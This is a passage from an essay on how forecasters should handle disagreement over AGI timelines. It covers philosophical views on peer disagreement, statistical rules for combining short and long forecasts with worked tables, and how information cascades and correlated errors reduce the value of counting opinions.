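The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities and update by Bayes' rule cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. People sometimes cite this theorem to show that disagreements like Nadia and Owen's are irrational, but as Kelly points out, it applies only to people who start with the same probabilities. Nadia and Owen started with different ones, so the theorem doesn't require them to agree.

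The opposing position, the uniqueness thesis, is that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational level of confidence in a given claim. Feldman endorses it, and Roger White has argued for it at length. If they are right, at least one of Nadia and Owen has made a mistake, perhaps in choosing a starting probability.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues against uniqueness by pointing out that it would require you to see an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before you may believe that all ravens are black. The general rules of good reasoning don't seem able to supply such a number. It is just as hard to see how they could make 37% the only rational probability for AGI by 2035 and 36% a mistake.

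White replies that permissivism would make beliefs arbitrary. He imagines that you can either study the evidence about a claim or randomly take one of two pills, one that would make you believe the claim and one that would make you disbelieve it. If both beliefs are rational, a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying. Schoenfield answers that people have epistemic standards, ways of weighing evidence that they expect to lead to the truth. Nadia would refuse a pill that might give her Owen's timeline because, by her own standards, his is less likely to be accurate. Nadia can't defend her standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield thinks the same is true of someone who believes in uniqueness.

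### When permissivism lets a forecaster stay put

Believing in permissivism isn't enough to justify ignoring a peer. When you set aside your reasoning on a question, Schoenfield says, you might worry that your conclusion is false or that it is irrational. She thinks only the second worry requires you to lower your confidence. If the first did too, people would have to give up their beliefs whenever the evidence allowed either answer, and permissivism would be false.

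The restaurant sum has only one rational answer, so your friend's answer of $45 is evidence that you may have reasoned badly, and you should become less confident in $43. But if Nadia has good reason to think that she and Owen are both rational, his 20% isn't evidence that she has reasoned badly. She may keep her 80%, and by the same argument he may keep his 20%.

On Schoenfield's account, forecasters can use this argument only if they accept that the rival timeline is just as rational as their own. They can't use it while accusing people with longer timelines of denial or calling people with shorter timelines victims of hype.

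How people acquired their standards may matter too. Schoenfield discusses a philosopher who studied at Oxford and came to accept a distinction he would have rejected if he had studied at Harvard. She thinks he has more reason to worry than someone who has held a belief since childhood, because a belief acquired this late may conflict with standards he already had. An economist who learned in graduate school to expect steady growth should ask whether that expectation fits the rest of what he believes, and so should a researcher who began to expect AGI by 2030 a few months after joining a lab.

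Simpson (2017, *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*) argues that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem White raised. A conciliationist can also object that forecasters want to be accurate, which being rational doesn't guarantee. If Nadia thinks Owen's standards usually lead to forecasts as good as hers, she has no reason to expect her standards to do better here, as Christensen argued about the two doctors. If she thinks her standards usually do better, she is relying on a claim about accuracy that past forecasts can test.

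The distance between the forecasts matters as well. In Kelly's example of permissivism, one person is 70% confident and the other slightly less. Nadia and Owen need a much stronger version, on which one person can rationally think AGI by 2035 likely while another, with the same evidence, rationally thinks it unlikely. Schoenfield defends that version, but forecasters could accept Kelly's example and still think that 80% and 20% can't both be rational.

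Schoenfield has since expressed some doubt about how much the question matters. In a talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, she suggests that on some views permissivists and their opponents come very close to disagreeing only about words.

### Insight and secrets

A forecaster may feel that she has an insight she can't explain. Peter van Inwagen believes that people could not have free will if earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything they do. David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, understood all his arguments and still disagreed. Van Inwagen's best guess, in a 1996 essay, was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked but didn't know how to communicate it.

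Forecasters on both sides could claim an insight from experience that they can't pass on. A lab researcher who has worked with new models every day for years may sense how little the models still lack, and an engineer who has spent as long installing software in hospitals may sense how much goes wrong between a working system and a useful one. Each may be right to trust that experience. But each also knows that the other has similar experience, and neither can compare their own insight with one they don't have. Unless one has some further reason to think theirs is better, the two insights give no reason to favour either timeline.

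Secret evidence is different, because its owner could explain it but isn't allowed to. Suppose Nadia works at a lab and has seen the results of an unreleased training run. They may justify part of her confidence, and since Owen hasn't seen them, she can't infer much from his opinion about how he would interpret them. But if she has evidence that Owen lacks, the two only appeared to be peers, and she is not holding firm against a peer in Kelly's sense. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* raises this objection to steadfast views that appeal to private evidence.

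Owen may have private evidence too. He might advise companies that have quietly abandoned AI projects, and his clients may forbid him to say so. He also knows that labs keep secrets, and may already have raised his forecast to allow for impressive results he hasn't seen. If so, Nadia would count those results twice by raising her forecast further above his because of them.

She can check how much her evidence should change her forecast by looking at the forecasts of colleagues who have seen the same results. If many of them still expect AGI after 2040, the results are less decisive than she thinks. She can also write down dated predictions and leave them with someone both sides trust until her employer lets her publish them. That won't help Owen now, but the accuracy of those predictions would later help him decide how seriously to take her next undisclosed reason.

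### Enoch on trusting yourself

If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, owning the first gives me no reason to believe it over yours. Kelly mentions cases like this because they make the equal-weight view look obvious. In *Not Just a Truthometer*, Enoch (2010) argues that the view goes wrong by comparing people to thermometers. He says we cannot and should not treat ourselves as "truthometers", his word for devices that merely have a certain probability of tracking the truth.

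Nadia can compare two thermometers without relying on either, but she has to rely on her own judgement to compare it with Owen's. When she reviews his past claims about AI, she counts as correct the ones she thinks were correct. On Enoch's account, because she can't leave her own point of view out of the comparison, it is reasonable for her to trust herself somewhat more than Owen when they disagree, unless she has a particular reason to doubt herself. Owen is in the same position.

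In his subtitle, Enoch advises taking oneself seriously "but not too seriously", and he doesn't suggest that people may simply ignore their peers. He thinks how far you should revise your view depends on what else you justifiably believe, so there is little to say about peer disagreement in general.

Conciliationists can accept that people have to trust their own judgement without accepting that they should favour themselves. Nadia has to use her own judgement to read a list of past forecasts and results, but she may conclude that Owen's forecasts were better. People can also check their own judgement for errors and correct it, as they would a measuring instrument, without needing a new theory of knowledge. Todd did this when he scored his own AI forecasts, found that they were usually too low, and changed his method.

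Enoch's argument is more persuasive about the parts of an AGI forecast that nobody has been able to test. When Nadia decides whether good test scores will lead to general ability, she has few results she could use to correct her judgement. But for the same reason, she has little evidence that her judgement is reliable. She may have to rely on it, but she should be less confident in her conclusion.

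### Lackey on justified confidence

In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) rejects both the view that a peer's disagreement always requires you to revise your belief and the view that it never does. She thinks whether you should revise depends partly on how much justified confidence you had in the belief and partly on what you know about your own situation.

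In one of her examples, a longtime colleague tells her that two and two don't make four. She was already justifiably certain that they do, and, as in Christensen's calculator case, she knows more about her own sincerity and alertness than about his. That personal information breaks the symmetry between them, so she can keep her belief and conclude that something is wrong with him.

We can estimate how much personal information is worth. Let *e* be the chance that a sincere, alert person gets a question wrong. Let *d* be the chance that my rival is joking, confused or insincere, and assume that any answer given in that state is wrong. I know that I am sincere and alert. If our errors are independent and exactly one of us is right, the odds that it is me are

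1 + *d* / [*e*(1 − *d*)] to 1.

For two plus two, *e* might be one in a million and *d* one in a thousand, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in my favour. But for a difficult forecast, *e* might be 40%. If *d* is 1%, I should then be only 50.6% confident that I am the one who is right. Even if a tenth of forecasters exaggerate to please investors or attract attention, so that *d* is 10%, I should be only 56% confident.

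Personal information is useful only when honest mistakes are rare, and they are common in forecasts about AI. Forecasters have failed to predict results that were only a year away, and surveyed researchers have given dates decades apart depending on how the question was worded. No one's AGI date, early or late, seems likely to be as justified as Lackey's view requires.

In parts of a timeline dispute, a forecaster can be certain that a rival has made a mistake. If the rival gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, at least one of those numbers is wrong, because if AGI arrives by 2035, it has also arrived by 2040. The forecaster needn't become less confident of this because the rival insists on both numbers.

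Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, objects that Lackey's view permits dogmatism. I always know more about my own sincerity and alertness than about anyone else's, so on the most straightforward reading, personal information breaks the symmetry in every dispute where I have high justified confidence. Based on the numbers above, one could partly answer this objection by giving personal information only as much weight as the chance of insincerity or confusion warrants. That would block most dogmatism but leave forecasters with almost no use for Lackey's view.

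### Yudkowsky on failing experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against conciliation as a general policy in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He calls the policy modest epistemology. He accepts that amateurs shouldn't expect to outguess the price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who spotted a mistake could make money by correcting it. But many institutions don't reward anyone for fixing their mistakes, and in others the people who know better can't get their knowledge to the decision-makers. Yudkowsky thinks outsiders can sometimes recognise these conditions and reasonably conclude that the experts in charge are wrong.

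Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He agreed with economists who argued that the bank was creating far too little money, at great cost to the country. He thought its leaders could persist in this because they lost little personally when the economy did badly. In 2013, a new governor loosened the policy, and Yudkowsky takes the growth that followed as confirmation. He had picked one group of experts over another without working out a new theory of money. He thinks people can pick between experts in this way much more often than they can improve on every expert.

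Yudkowsky's argument has an advantage over simply calling a rival wrong. A forecaster can often examine someone's incentives without relying on any disputed reasoning about AGI, as the independence principle requires. Nadia could point to academics' fear of overpromising, and Owen to lab staff's shares in their companies. Hardly anybody can profit today by correcting a forecast for 2050, so errors in AGI dates aren't corrected the way errors in share prices are.

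Both criticisms are plausible, so it is hard to justify using only one of them. They also get little support from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, where people in different professions gave similar forecasts. Incentives may still affect frontier-lab staff or particular individuals.

Bad incentives can make experts unreliable without making their critics right. If Nadia shows that academics are too cautious, she has a reason to give their dates less weight, but she still needs her own evidence for 80%. The Bank of Japan case is also a poor guide to how often such criticism succeeds, because Yudkowsky chose it after seeing the result. To find out, one would have to count every time people decided that experts' incentives had failed, including the times the experts turned out to be right. A forecaster can start such a count by writing down each such judgement when she makes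 it.

### Which side can use these arguments

Kelly distinguishes steadfast views that allow both peers to hold firm reasonably from those that allow at most one to do so. If Schoenfield is right, Nadia may stay at 80% and Owen at 20%. Enoch's argument would also apply to both, though it would let each keep only some of their confidence. Lackey's would apply to both if both could ever be confident enough to use it. These arguments defend the forecasters' rationality, but they don't help a government decide which forecast to plan for, because they support both equally.

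The right-reasons view supports holding firm only for the person who has read the evidence correctly, and under the total-evidence view that person should change their forecast less than the other person. Incommunicable insight justifies holding firm only if the insight is genuine, and Yudkowsky's argument applies only to someone who has correctly identified a failure among the experts. Nadia and Owen each believe that they meet these conditions. If both try to follow the rule "hold firm if you are right", both will hold firm, and one of them will break the rule without knowing it.

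Kelly's answer is that people are not completely blind to how well they have reasoned, and that deciding who has read the evidence correctly is a hard question. This is a fair account of what makes a belief reasonable, but a forecaster also needs to know how reliably she must pick the correct reading. Suppose again that one of the two forecasts is exactly what the evidence supports, and call the distance between them *g*. If she splits the difference, her squared error is always *g*²/4. If she adopts whichever forecast she thinks is correct, her squared error is zero when she chooses well and *g*² when she chooses badly. Choosing a side therefore gives her a lower average error only if she picks the correct forecast more than 75% of the time, whatever the size of the gap. By that standard, even if Barnett had a 60% chance of being the one who was right, he should not simply have kept his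 own forecast over Erdil's.

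## How to combine a short and a long forecast

Two forecasters who give each other's views equal weight still have to choose a rule for combining their probabilities. According to the philosopher Weber, the standard interpretation of the equal-weight view is that each should adopt the arithmetic mean, which turns 70% and 10% into 40%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) argue in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that equal weight requires only that the result stay the same if the two people swap probabilities. Many rules satisfy that condition, and they can give very different dates for AGI.

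### The same event and the same starting date

In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) combined two forecasts of when the first hard freeze of autumn would reach places in and near Norway. They first agreed with Norwegian farmers to define a hard freeze as a day with a mean temperature below 0 °C. One forecast dated from 1 September and the other from 30 September, so they started both from 1 October and assumed that the freeze had not come by then.

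Two AGI forecasts have to be about the same event before they can be combined. Suppose Maya gives an even chance that AI will be *able* to do half of all office jobs by 2040, and Tom gives an even chance that AI will actually be *doing* half of them by 2050. If Tom expects the second event to come ten years after the first, whenever the first happens, then moving his whole forecast ten years earlier gives his forecast for the first event. His median for that event is 2040, the same as Maya's. The delay has to be Tom's own estimate, because Maya may expect a different one.

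If Tom can't estimate the delay, his forecast still sets a lower limit. AI must be able to do the jobs before it does them, so his probability that AI will be able to do them by any given year must be at least as high as his probability that it will be doing them by then.

Some forecasts can't be averaged because they predict different events. In the Forethought essay, Ord reports that Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, while Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. Either event could happen without the other. AI might double the pace of science while many remote jobs still need people, or it might take over remote work while slow experiments hold science back. An average of 2038 and 2045 would therefore not be a forecast of either one. The two forecasts should be kept separate until Ord or Erdil also forecasts the other's event.

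Old forecasts also need updating. Suppose someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If 2026 ends without AGI, 80 points of her original probability remain, and 30 of those are for AGI arriving by the end of 2032. Her probability of AGI by then should therefore be 30/80, or 37.5%, before she considers any other news.

### Four rules and one example

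Let *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) be the probabilities that two forecasters give to AGI arriving within *t* years, and let *w* be the weight on the first forecaster.

The *linear pool* averages the probabilities: *F*(*t*) = *wF*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*)*F*₂(*t*).

The *logarithmic pool* combines the densities *f*₁ and *f*₂, which show how concentrated each forecaster's probability is around each date. It multiplies *f*₁(*t*)^*w* by *f*₂(*t*)^(1 − *w*) and rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

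The *geometric mean of odds* turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). With equal weights, it multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability.

*Quantile averaging* averages dates instead of probabilities. For each percentage, it averages the two dates by which the forecasters' cumulative probabilities reach that percentage.

Suppose both forecasts are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The short forecast has a median of 4 years and the long one a median of 24. Both have a log standard deviation of 1, so each 80% interval runs from the median divided by 3.6 to the median multiplied by 3.6. The table shows the results of combining the forecasts with equal weights.

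| | Chance of AGI within 4 years | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecast | 50% | 4 years | 1.1 to 14 years |
| Long forecast | 3.7% | 24 years | 6.7 to 86 years |
| Linear pool | 26.8% | 9.8 years | 1.7 to 56 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 18.5% | 9.8 years | 2.7 to 35 years |
| Geometric mean of odds, at each date | 16.3% | 9.8 years | 3.0 to 32 years |
| Arithmetic average of quantiles | 10.5% | 14 years | 3.9 to 50 years |

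All four rules treat the forecasters equally, but the highest chance of AGI within four years that any rule gives is about two and a half times the lowest. Comparing only the combined medians would hide most of this difference, because three of the four are √(4 × 24), the point halfway between the two forecasters' medians on a logarithmic scale.

Now suppose the short forecast deserves three times as much weight as the long one, perhaps because of the forecasters' records.

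| Weights of 3 to 1 for the short forecast | Chance of AGI within 4 years | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 38.4% | 5.7 years | 1.3 to 35 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 32.7% | 6.3 years | 1.7 to 23 years |
| Geometric mean of odds, at each date | 30.6% | 6.4 years | 1.9 to 21 years |
| Arithmetic average of quantiles | 20.9% | 9.0 years | 2.5 to 32 years |

With the weights reversed, the chances within four years are 15%, 9%, 8% and 6%, in the same order. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of weights. Someone who gives the short forecast three times the weight of the long one but averages quantiles gets a 21% chance of AGI within four years, which is less than they would get from a linear pool with equal weights.

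### What each rule assumes

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the rules statisticians had proposed for combining forecasts and includes an annotated bibliography. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, recommend it as a survey of the impossibility theorems, which prove that no rule can have every attractive property. One theorem shows that a rule can always have two properties that sound reasonable only if it copies one person's forecast and ignores the rest. The first property is that the combined probability of a claim depends only on the probabilities people gave to that claim. The second is that if everyone agrees that two claims are independent given a third, the combined forecast keeps them so.

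The linear pool has the first property. It makes most sense if one of the two forecasters has roughly the right model and nobody knows which. Each forecaster's weight is then the probability that their model is the right one. The pooled distribution is wide because it keeps all the early dates from one model and all the late dates from the other.

A linear pool can have two peaks with a dip between them, which people sometimes raise as an objection. In the worked example it has a single peak and a long tail, because the two curves overlap a good deal. If both log standard deviations were 0.5 instead of 1, the pool would have one peak at about 3 years and another at about 19. In that case, the logarithmic pool would put 80% of its probability between 5.2 and 18.6 years, a period to which each forecaster would give only a 30% chance.

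Averaging a short and a long forecast can produce a distribution with two peaks and a dip between them. This shape is informative when the forecasts come from rival theories. One forecaster may think that existing methods will soon produce AGI, and the other that those methods will fail and their replacement will take decades. If either is right, AGI will come early or late rather than in between. But if the forecasters agree about what AGI needs and differ only over how fast computing power will grow, growth could easily fall between their two estimates. The dip would then appear only because nobody with a middle estimate took part.

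The logarithmic pool suits this second case, where both forecasts are imperfect estimates of the same quantity. It gives the most weight to dates that both people find plausible, but it can be much too narrow. Learning that a peer disagrees by a factor of a hundred ought to make anyone less certain, but when two lognormal forecasts are equally wide, their logarithmic pool is exactly as wide, however far apart they are. With medians of 4 and 400 years, its 80% interval would run from 11 to 144 years, which is no wider in proportion to the median than either original interval.

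The logarithmic pool also gives more influence to the more confident forecaster. If the short forecaster's log standard deviation were 0.5 and the long forecaster's stayed at 1, equal weights would give a median of 5.7 years instead of 9.8. The linear pool's median would fall too, but only to 7.3. The logarithmic pool also gives zero probability to any period that either forecaster gives zero, so one overconfident forecaster can rule out AGI before 2030 whatever the other thinks.

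The geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pool applied to a question with two answers, such as whether AGI will arrive within four years. It gives 16.3%, instead of the 18.5% from pooling the forecasts over dates, because it uses only each person's total probability for the four years and ignores how they spread it over dates. It has the same weakness when someone answers 0% or 100%.

Averaging quantiles assumes that the forecasters are about equally uncertain and disagree mainly about where to centre their forecasts. The result depends on the scale. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times gives the same forecast here as the logarithmic pool, while averaging the times themselves makes the result depend mostly on the longer forecast. The method also fails at high quantiles if a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive. If she gives "never" a 20% chance, there is no date by which she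 thinks AGI is 90% likely to have arrived, so she has no 90% quantile to average.

### Calibration and the case for extremizing

A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, of the events they give a 30% chance, about 30% happen. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

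Averaging two calibrated forecasts can give a probability that is too close to 50%. Suppose half of a large set of events will happen, and two forecasters get independent evidence about each one that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both say 80%, the average is also 80%. But both pieces of evidence point to "yes" for 64% of the events that happen and only 4% of those that don't, so when both forecasters say 80%, the event happens 64/68, or about 94%, of the time.

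This is the case for *extremizing*, which means moving an average probability further from 50%. Ranjan and Gneiting extremize the linear pool with a beta distribution curve fitted to past results. One moderate curve turns an average *p* into 3*p*² − 2*p*³. In the worked example, it would lower the chance of AGI within four years from 26.8% to 17.7% and shorten the 80% interval to 2.9–33 years, close to what the logarithmic pool gives.

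*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) finds that the linear pool becomes more underconfident as the forecasters' opinions grow more diverse. It proposes trimming some of the forecasts before averaging, which doesn't help someone who has only two forecasts.

Extremizing is harder to justify for AGI dates. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends to widen forecasts, and they think this helps explain why it has worked so well in practice. Individual forecasts are often too narrow, as AI forecasters' were for the MATH test, and pooling corrects this. The two camps also share much of their evidence, so we learn less from their agreement about a date than in the example with separate evidence.

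Cunen and colleagues estimate the weight and the beta curve's two parameters from past forecasts and their outcomes, but nobody has such data for AGI. A forecaster who extremizes therefore has to choose the amount by judgement, and people who want a narrower forecast can always choose more. I would leave a linear pool of AGI dates as it is unless there were good evidence that the original forecasts were calibrated and based on largely separate information.

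### Equal weights do not stay equal

Suppose we draw 1,000 possible futures from the short forecast and 1,000 from the long one. AGI arrives within four years in 500 of the first set and 37 of the second. If four years pass without AGI, only the other 500 and 963 futures are still possible. Of these, 34% come from the short forecast and 66% from the long one, so a linear pool that started with equal weights should now use these percentages as its weights.

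If four years pass without AGI, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the long forecast, because the long forecaster gave that outcome a 96% chance and the short forecaster gave it 50%. Cunen and colleagues propose a rule called hazard blending, which compares the number of simulated seasons that freeze on each date with the number that haven't frozen yet. This rule makes the same adjustment automatically if both forecasts have equally many simulations and every simulation runs until the freeze.

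People who average the two forecasts equally each time they meet will get a different answer. After four years without AGI, the short forecast gives it a 51% chance of arriving in the next four years, and the long forecast gives it 10%. Weighting the short forecast at 34% and the long one at 66% gives a combined chance of 24%, while weighting them equally gives 31%.

A plan to average the two forecasts equally again each year is inconsistent even at the start. The average chance of AGI is 4.2% in the first year and, if AGI doesn't arrive, 9.1%, 10.1% and 10.1% in the next three. These imply a 29.6% chance of AGI within four years, but averaging the two four-year forecasts today gives 26.8%.

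Jehle and Fitelson found this problem in the equal-weight view itself. In their example, two people consider claims *p* and *q*:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 10% | 55% |
| Only *p* true | 20% | 25% |
| Only *q* true | 30% | 15% |
| Neither true | 40% | 5% |

Suppose they learn that *p* is true and then average their probabilities for *q*. The first gives *q* 33% and the second gives it 69%, so they settle on 51%. If they average everything first and then learn that *p* is true, they get 32.5/55, or 59%. The order shouldn't matter, because they end up with the same information. Averaging also leads them both to think that *p* makes *q* more likely, even though each of them had thought it made *q* slightly less likely.

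Jehle and Fitelson consider letting the two people end up close to the average rather than exactly on it. In this example, at least one of their probabilities must then differ from the average by more than six percentage points. No rule of this kind can guarantee both that the two people end with identical probabilities and that they move equally far, so they must choose between the two. Jehle and Fitelson don't recommend either version, and say their aim is to show how hard it is to state the view precisely.

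Changing the weights after learning *p* removes the dependence on order. The first person gave *p* a 30% chance and the second gave it 80%, so their weights should become 27% and 73%. The weighted average of 33% and 69% is then 59%, the same result as averaging first and then updating on *p*. This keeps the spirit of the equal-weight view, since the two start with equal weights and only their success in predicting *p* separates them, but it means that peers' weights need not stay equal.

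The weights in a logarithmic pool don't need to change when forecasters learn that AGI hasn't arrived. Learning this removes the same early dates from both densities and leaves the proportions among later dates unchanged, so pooling before or after the update gives the same result. In the example, both orders give AGI a 29% chance of arriving in the second four years. Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each deadline gives 26% or 30%, depending on the order.

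The shift to 34% and 66% assumes that both people have kept their original models and that the conditions assumed in their forecasts have held. If governments had stopped large training runs for two of the four years, a forecast that assumed no deliberate slowdown would lose less weight.

### When agreement should raise confidence

None of the four rules, when applied to a single yes-or-no question, can give an event a higher probability than both forecasters gave it. Easwaran and colleagues think this limit is a mistake. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and then hears that an equally good colleague independently reached 96%. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, although the colleague has confirmed the dose.

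Their alternative, which they call Upco, multiplies the odds without taking a root. For two people with probabilities *p* and *q*, both should move to

*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

The doctors end up at 99.8%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect *synergy*. They show that Upco matches Bayes' rule if I think that my peer's evidence is independent of mine and that her chance of reporting a given probability is proportional to that probability when the claim is true, and to one minus that probability when it is false. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a related result by Dietrich that when the opinions are about objective chances, Upco in effect adds my peer's evidence to mine, even if she never describes it.

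The simple Upco formula treats 50% as the answer of someone with no evidence. That is wrong for AGI within four years, where 50% is a bold forecast. In the worked example, the formula would combine 50% and 3.7% into 3.7%, so the short forecaster's view would have no effect. Easwaran and colleagues let people set another neutral point, such as the probability that both forecasters would give on their common background knowledge. The combined odds are then the product of the two forecasters' odds divided by the odds at that point.

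In the earlier example, two forecasters both started at 20% and reached 33% and 60% on separate evidence. With 20% as the neutral point, the combined odds are 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 0.25, or 3 to 1. That is 75%, the same probability they would reach by sharing the evidence itself. If both had said 40%, they should move to 64%.

Agreement justifies a much smaller rise when forecasters share their evidence. Easwaran and colleagues adapt Christensen's example of the two meteorologists so that both know their shared data supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% confident that 60% is the correct reading, and so gives rain a 55% chance. When they find that they agree, they should become 90% confident in that reading, but this raises the chance of rain only to 58%. The chance of rain can never pass 60%, however many colleagues agree. Two forecasters who have read METR's assessment of Anthropic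 and given similar dates are closer to these meteorologists than to the two doctors.

Upco's result also depends on how one divides the possible arrival dates. In the worked example, it gives a 3.7% chance of AGI within four years if the only options are "within four years" and "later". Treating each calendar year as a separate option gives about 29%, while using periods that grow longer with distance, each ending 10% further from today than it began, gives about 10%. The logarithmic pool gives roughly 18.5% with either of the last two divisions. Easwaran and colleagues advise choosing divisions that match what the peer knows, but a forecaster rarely knows whether a peer can distinguish between single years or only between decades.

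Upco is convenient for people who consult several peers because the order doesn't affect the result. With probabilities of 30%, 50% and 80%, repeated averaging in pairs gives 60% if the 80% comes last and 52.5% if the 50% comes last, while Upco gives 63% in either order. But Upco counts the same evidence twice if the peers have already updated on one another, and AGI forecasters do this often enough to make plain Upco risky.

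### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts concern different events, and neither forecaster can supply a conversion | None | Whether one forecast at least sets a limit on the other |
| The forecasts come from rival theories, and one is probably right | Linear pool | Whether the weights reflect the time since the forecasts were made |
| Both are estimates of the same uncertain trend, and a date between them is plausible | Logarithmic pool | Whether the interval is wide enough, and whether either person gave a period no chance |
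| There is one yes-or-no question, and both answers are imperfect estimates | Geometric mean of odds | Answers near 0% or 100% |
| Only a few dates are available, such as medians and 80% intervals | Quantile average on a logarithmic scale | Any probability that AGI never arrives |
| The forecasters have separate evidence that they cannot share | Upco, with an agreed neutral point | Whether the evidence really is separate |

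For most disputes between short and long timelines, I would start with the linear pool. The two camps usually disagree about what AGI requires, so their forecasts are more like rival theories than two readings of one trend. Forecasters have also been surprised so often that a forecast that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

Working out a second rule too can help show whether the choice of rule would change a decision. Suppose an organisation would start emergency preparations if AGI had at least a 20% chance of arriving within four years. With equal weights, the linear pool gives a probability of at least 20%, while the other three rules give less. The organisation would then need to decide whether the two forecasts are rival theories before relying on any of these figures. If its threshold were 5%, all four rules would meet it, and the organisation could start preparing without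 deciding that question.

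## How to count opinions that depend on one another

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each person is more likely than not to be right and their mistakes are independent. If 21 such people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time. Under these conditions, if 20 forecasters expected AGI by 2035 and five expected it after 2050, the larger camp would deserve more weight. But AGI forecasters read each other's work, so their mistakes are probably not independent.

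### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes what happens when people decide in turn and can see all the earlier choices. Suppose people announce one after another whether they think AGI will arrive by 2040. They all start at 50%, and each has a piece of private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. They hear the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. Anyone left at exactly 50% tosses a fair coin to decide what to announce.

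1. Ada goes first and follows her evidence. Suppose she says yes.
2. Ben can tell that Ada's evidence pointed to yes. If his does too, he says yes. If it points to no, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses the coin.
3. Cleo has heard two yeses. Ada's evidence certainly pointed to yes and Ben's probably did, so Cleo is at 63% before she considers her own. Even if her evidence points to no, she only falls to 53%, so she says yes.
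4. Cleo would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so her announcement tells Dev nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

Everyone from Cleo onward is in an informational cascade, also called a deference cascade when it involves stated opinions. If Ada and Ben had disagreed, their announcements would have cancelled out and Cleo would have relied on her own evidence.

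Suppose the right answer is yes. The first two people both say yes 48% of the time and both say no 28%. In the other 24% they disagree, and the next pair starts again with the same chances. The crowd therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. A thousand people deciding in turn are barely more likely to be right than one person alone, and much less likely than 21 people voting separately.

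The result depends partly on the assumption that people at 50% toss a coin. If they followed their own evidence instead, Ben's announcement would always reveal his evidence, and the crowd would be right 69% of the time.

A respected first speaker can make matters worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, considers a first speaker whose evidence is slightly better than everyone else's. If Ada's evidence is right 61% of the time, Ben should follow her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone else. The crowd is then right only 61% of the time. The survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, which limited this kind of influence. A forecasting group could likewise ask its best-known member to speak last.

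Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in one knows that it rests on little evidence, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it. A camp that changes its forecasts soon after a single report may have been in a cascade, or it may have responded sensibly to strong evidence.

AGI forecasters can avoid a strict cascade by announcing probabilities instead of choosing a side. If Ada says 60% and Ben then says 69%, Cleo can work out that Ben's evidence agreed with Ada's, but only if she knows that Ben had heard Ada's number. If she thinks he reached 69% alone, she will count Ada's evidence twice.

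### The effective number of opinions

Forecasters can make the same mistakes without copying anyone. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

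Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of a single forecaster's error by [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. Averaging *m* independent forecasters would multiply it by 1/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters count as | 20 count as | 100 count as | Upper limit |
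|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent ones. Adding more forecasters never raises this effective number above 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives this limit for combined probabilities. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey would count as fewer than ten.

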